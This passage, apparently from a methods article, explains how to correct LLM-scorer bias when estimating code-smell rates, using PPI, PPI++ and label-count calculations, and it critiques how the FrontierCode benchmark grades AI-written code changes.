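Suppose the scorer flags 22.6% of 10,000 methods, and people label another 500. They find 95 smelly methods (19.0%), of which the scorer flags 76. It also flags 41 of the 405 clean ones, for a total of 117 (23.4%). The estimated bias is 23.4 − 19.0 = 4.4 points, and the PPI estimate is 22.6 − 4.4 = 18.2%.

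Plain PPI gives the scorer's verdicts full weight, which can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone if the scorer is poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, chosen from the data, that reduces the influence of poor verdicts. For yes/no verdicts there is an equivalent method that is easier to follow, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show. The team works out how often people call a flagged method smelly (76 of 117) and how often they call an unflagged one smelly (19 of 383), then applies these shares to the large set:

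0.226 × 76/117 + 0.774 × 19/383 = 18.5%

The next table compares the methods on this example, in which the true rate is 18%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 22.6% | ±0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 19.0% | ±3.4 points |
| Correction formula | 17.9% | ±4.2 points |
| PPI | 18.2% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 18.5% | ±2.6 points |

The raw verdicts give the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that misses the true rate. The correction formula is less precise than ignoring the scorer, because it relies on a recall estimate from only 95 smelly methods and then divides by 0.70.

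Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats using the same labels for human evaluation alone. By their formula, if 18% of items are smelly and the scorer's recall equals its specificity, both must be about 0.90 or higher. None of the seven scorers they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

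PPI's weakness is that the labelled sample must resemble the code under study. If the 500 labels came from a project where 40% of methods were smelly, this scorer would underestimate the rate there by 2 points. PPI would then add those 2 points to 22.6%, giving 24.6% for a code base whose true rate is 18%. The correction formula would still give 18% if recall and specificity were the same in both projects. PPI++ is the better choice for a team that can label a random sample of its own code.

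### How many labels a study needs

The number of human labels needed for a 95% margin of error is roughly

labels = 3.84 × variance per label / margin²

The table applies the variance formulas of Chen, Lu and colleagues to the running example (18% smelly, recall 0.80, specificity 0.90). For human labels alone, the variance is p × (1 − p). For plain PPI, it is the share of items the scorer gets wrong minus the square of the scorer's bias. The table assumes that model verdicts are cheap enough to collect in practically unlimited numbers.

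| Method | Variance per label | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.148 | 230 | 630 | 1,420 |
| Correction formula | 0.209 | 320 | 890 | 2,010 |
| PPI | 0.116 | 180 | 490 | 1,110 |
| PPI++ | 0.087 | 130 | 370 | 830 |

With this fairly good scorer, PPI++ needs about 40% fewer labels. With a scorer that has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, it would need far fewer still, about 100 for a margin of 3 points.

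The saving in labels shrinks when smells are rare. If only 5% of methods are smelly, the scorer in the example makes so many false alarms that plain PPI needs about twice as many labels as human evaluation alone, while PPI++ still needs about 20% fewer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for such calculations.

Lee and colleagues estimate, more optimistically, that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. In their example, the apparent rate is 30% and the specificity is 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With an apparent rate of 50% and the same scorer, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

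Comparing two sources takes more labels because both estimates are uncertain. To get a margin of 3 points on the difference, each source needs twice as many labels as it would alone. With PPI++, that is about 740 labels per source, or 1,480 in total. If the sources are two models that wrote code for the same tasks, comparing them task by task can reduce this number.

### A validation procedure

A team that wants to report a smell rate or a comparison could proceed as follows:

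1. Write down the definition of the smell, the unit (a method, class or test) and the lowest severity that counts. Leaving out minor smells more than halves the rate in the MLCQ subset that Fahad and colleagues used, and no margin of error covers that choice.
2. Draw a random sample from each source, including items that the scorer did not flag. If flags are rare, the team can label flagged and unflagged items in equal numbers and then weight each group by its share of the whole.
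3. Have at least three people label every item separately, without seeing the scorer's verdict or who wrote the code. Keep the individual labels, and report how far the raters agree and what smell rate each of them would give. With three raters, 370 items require 1,110 ratings.
4. Estimate recall and specificity for each source, with intervals. With 95 smelly items, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of about 8 points.
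5. Report the raw rate, the adjusted rate and the interval for the adjusted rate. In a comparison, give an interval for the difference. If r + s is close to 1 for any source, rely on the human labels.

Most studies could not label enough items to rule out small differences in error rates between sources. A team would need about 530 labelled items from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.90 and 0.95. Adjusting for errors separately in each source avoids the need to prove that the error rates are equal.

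Researchers often check only the items that a tool flags. Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, ran Pylint, a static analysis tool for Python, on 232,715 methods and checked a random sample of its reports by hand. Precision was near zero for five of the 30 types of report, but in four of those five, the problem was that Pylint gave the wrong location within the method, which would not change a smell rate. Because the researchers checked only reported smells, they could not tell how many Pylint missed. Their stated margin of error, 15 points at 80% confidence, also requires fewer than 20 items per type.

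METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar choice when it asked maintainers whether they would accept code changes written by AI. The maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the automated tests of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and METR counted the rest as rejected. METR considers this reasonable because people had already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid solutions. The study can show how many passing changes maintainers would reject, but not how many good changes fail the tests.

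### FrontierCode, a benchmark partly graded by a model

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, measures whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept a model's change. It doesn't calculate smell rates, but some of its criteria concern the same qualities, such as readable code and sound design. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. Tests and other automatic checks cover most of what a program can verify, while an LLM grades code quality and passes a change if the score reaches a threshold. An LLM can also adapt the tests to an unusual solution or check whether a change stays within scope.

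A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it passes. Some blockers concern design. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote a warning message in a way that worked but could break if somebody later changed the logging function, and it failed a blocker for this. Another maintainer might have treated the same flaw as minor, and Lu and colleagues give no figures for agreement between maintainers.

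Each task's author checks the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid alternative to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author also writes four solutions meant to score at different levels, and other people review the task. These checks can expose badly written criteria. But the solutions, like injected smells, are made for these checks, so they cannot show how often the grader is wrong about the changes that competing models submit.

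The only accuracy figure in the post is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues describe it in two ways. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. The second claim also covers good solutions that a benchmark wrongly rejects. Both claims are about FrontierCode as a whole, and the post gives no separate error rates for the criteria that an LLM grades.

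Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, largely keeps this method and refers readers to the earlier post for details of grading and quality control. Cognition reports auditing the tasks more strictly. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the one the project originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version.

The new version also has 43% more blockers, which should catch more bad changes but creates more chances to reject a good one. Suppose each blocker wrongly fails 2% of good changes, independently of the others. Then 13% of good changes would score zero with seven blockers, and 18% would with ten. Averaging repeated runs, as FrontierCode does, reduces random variation but not this bias. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version also gave zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet. Wrong flags would lower a model's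 score too.

At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Kimi K3 with 17.7%. If Opus and Astra were equally good, wrongly giving zero to an extra 6% of Astra's creditable changes would be enough to produce the gap between them. Kimi K3's gap to Opus would require an extra 61%, so grading errors are very unlikely to explain it. Cognition could settle the order of the top two by having several maintainers blindly review a random sample of both models' changes, including those that scored zero.
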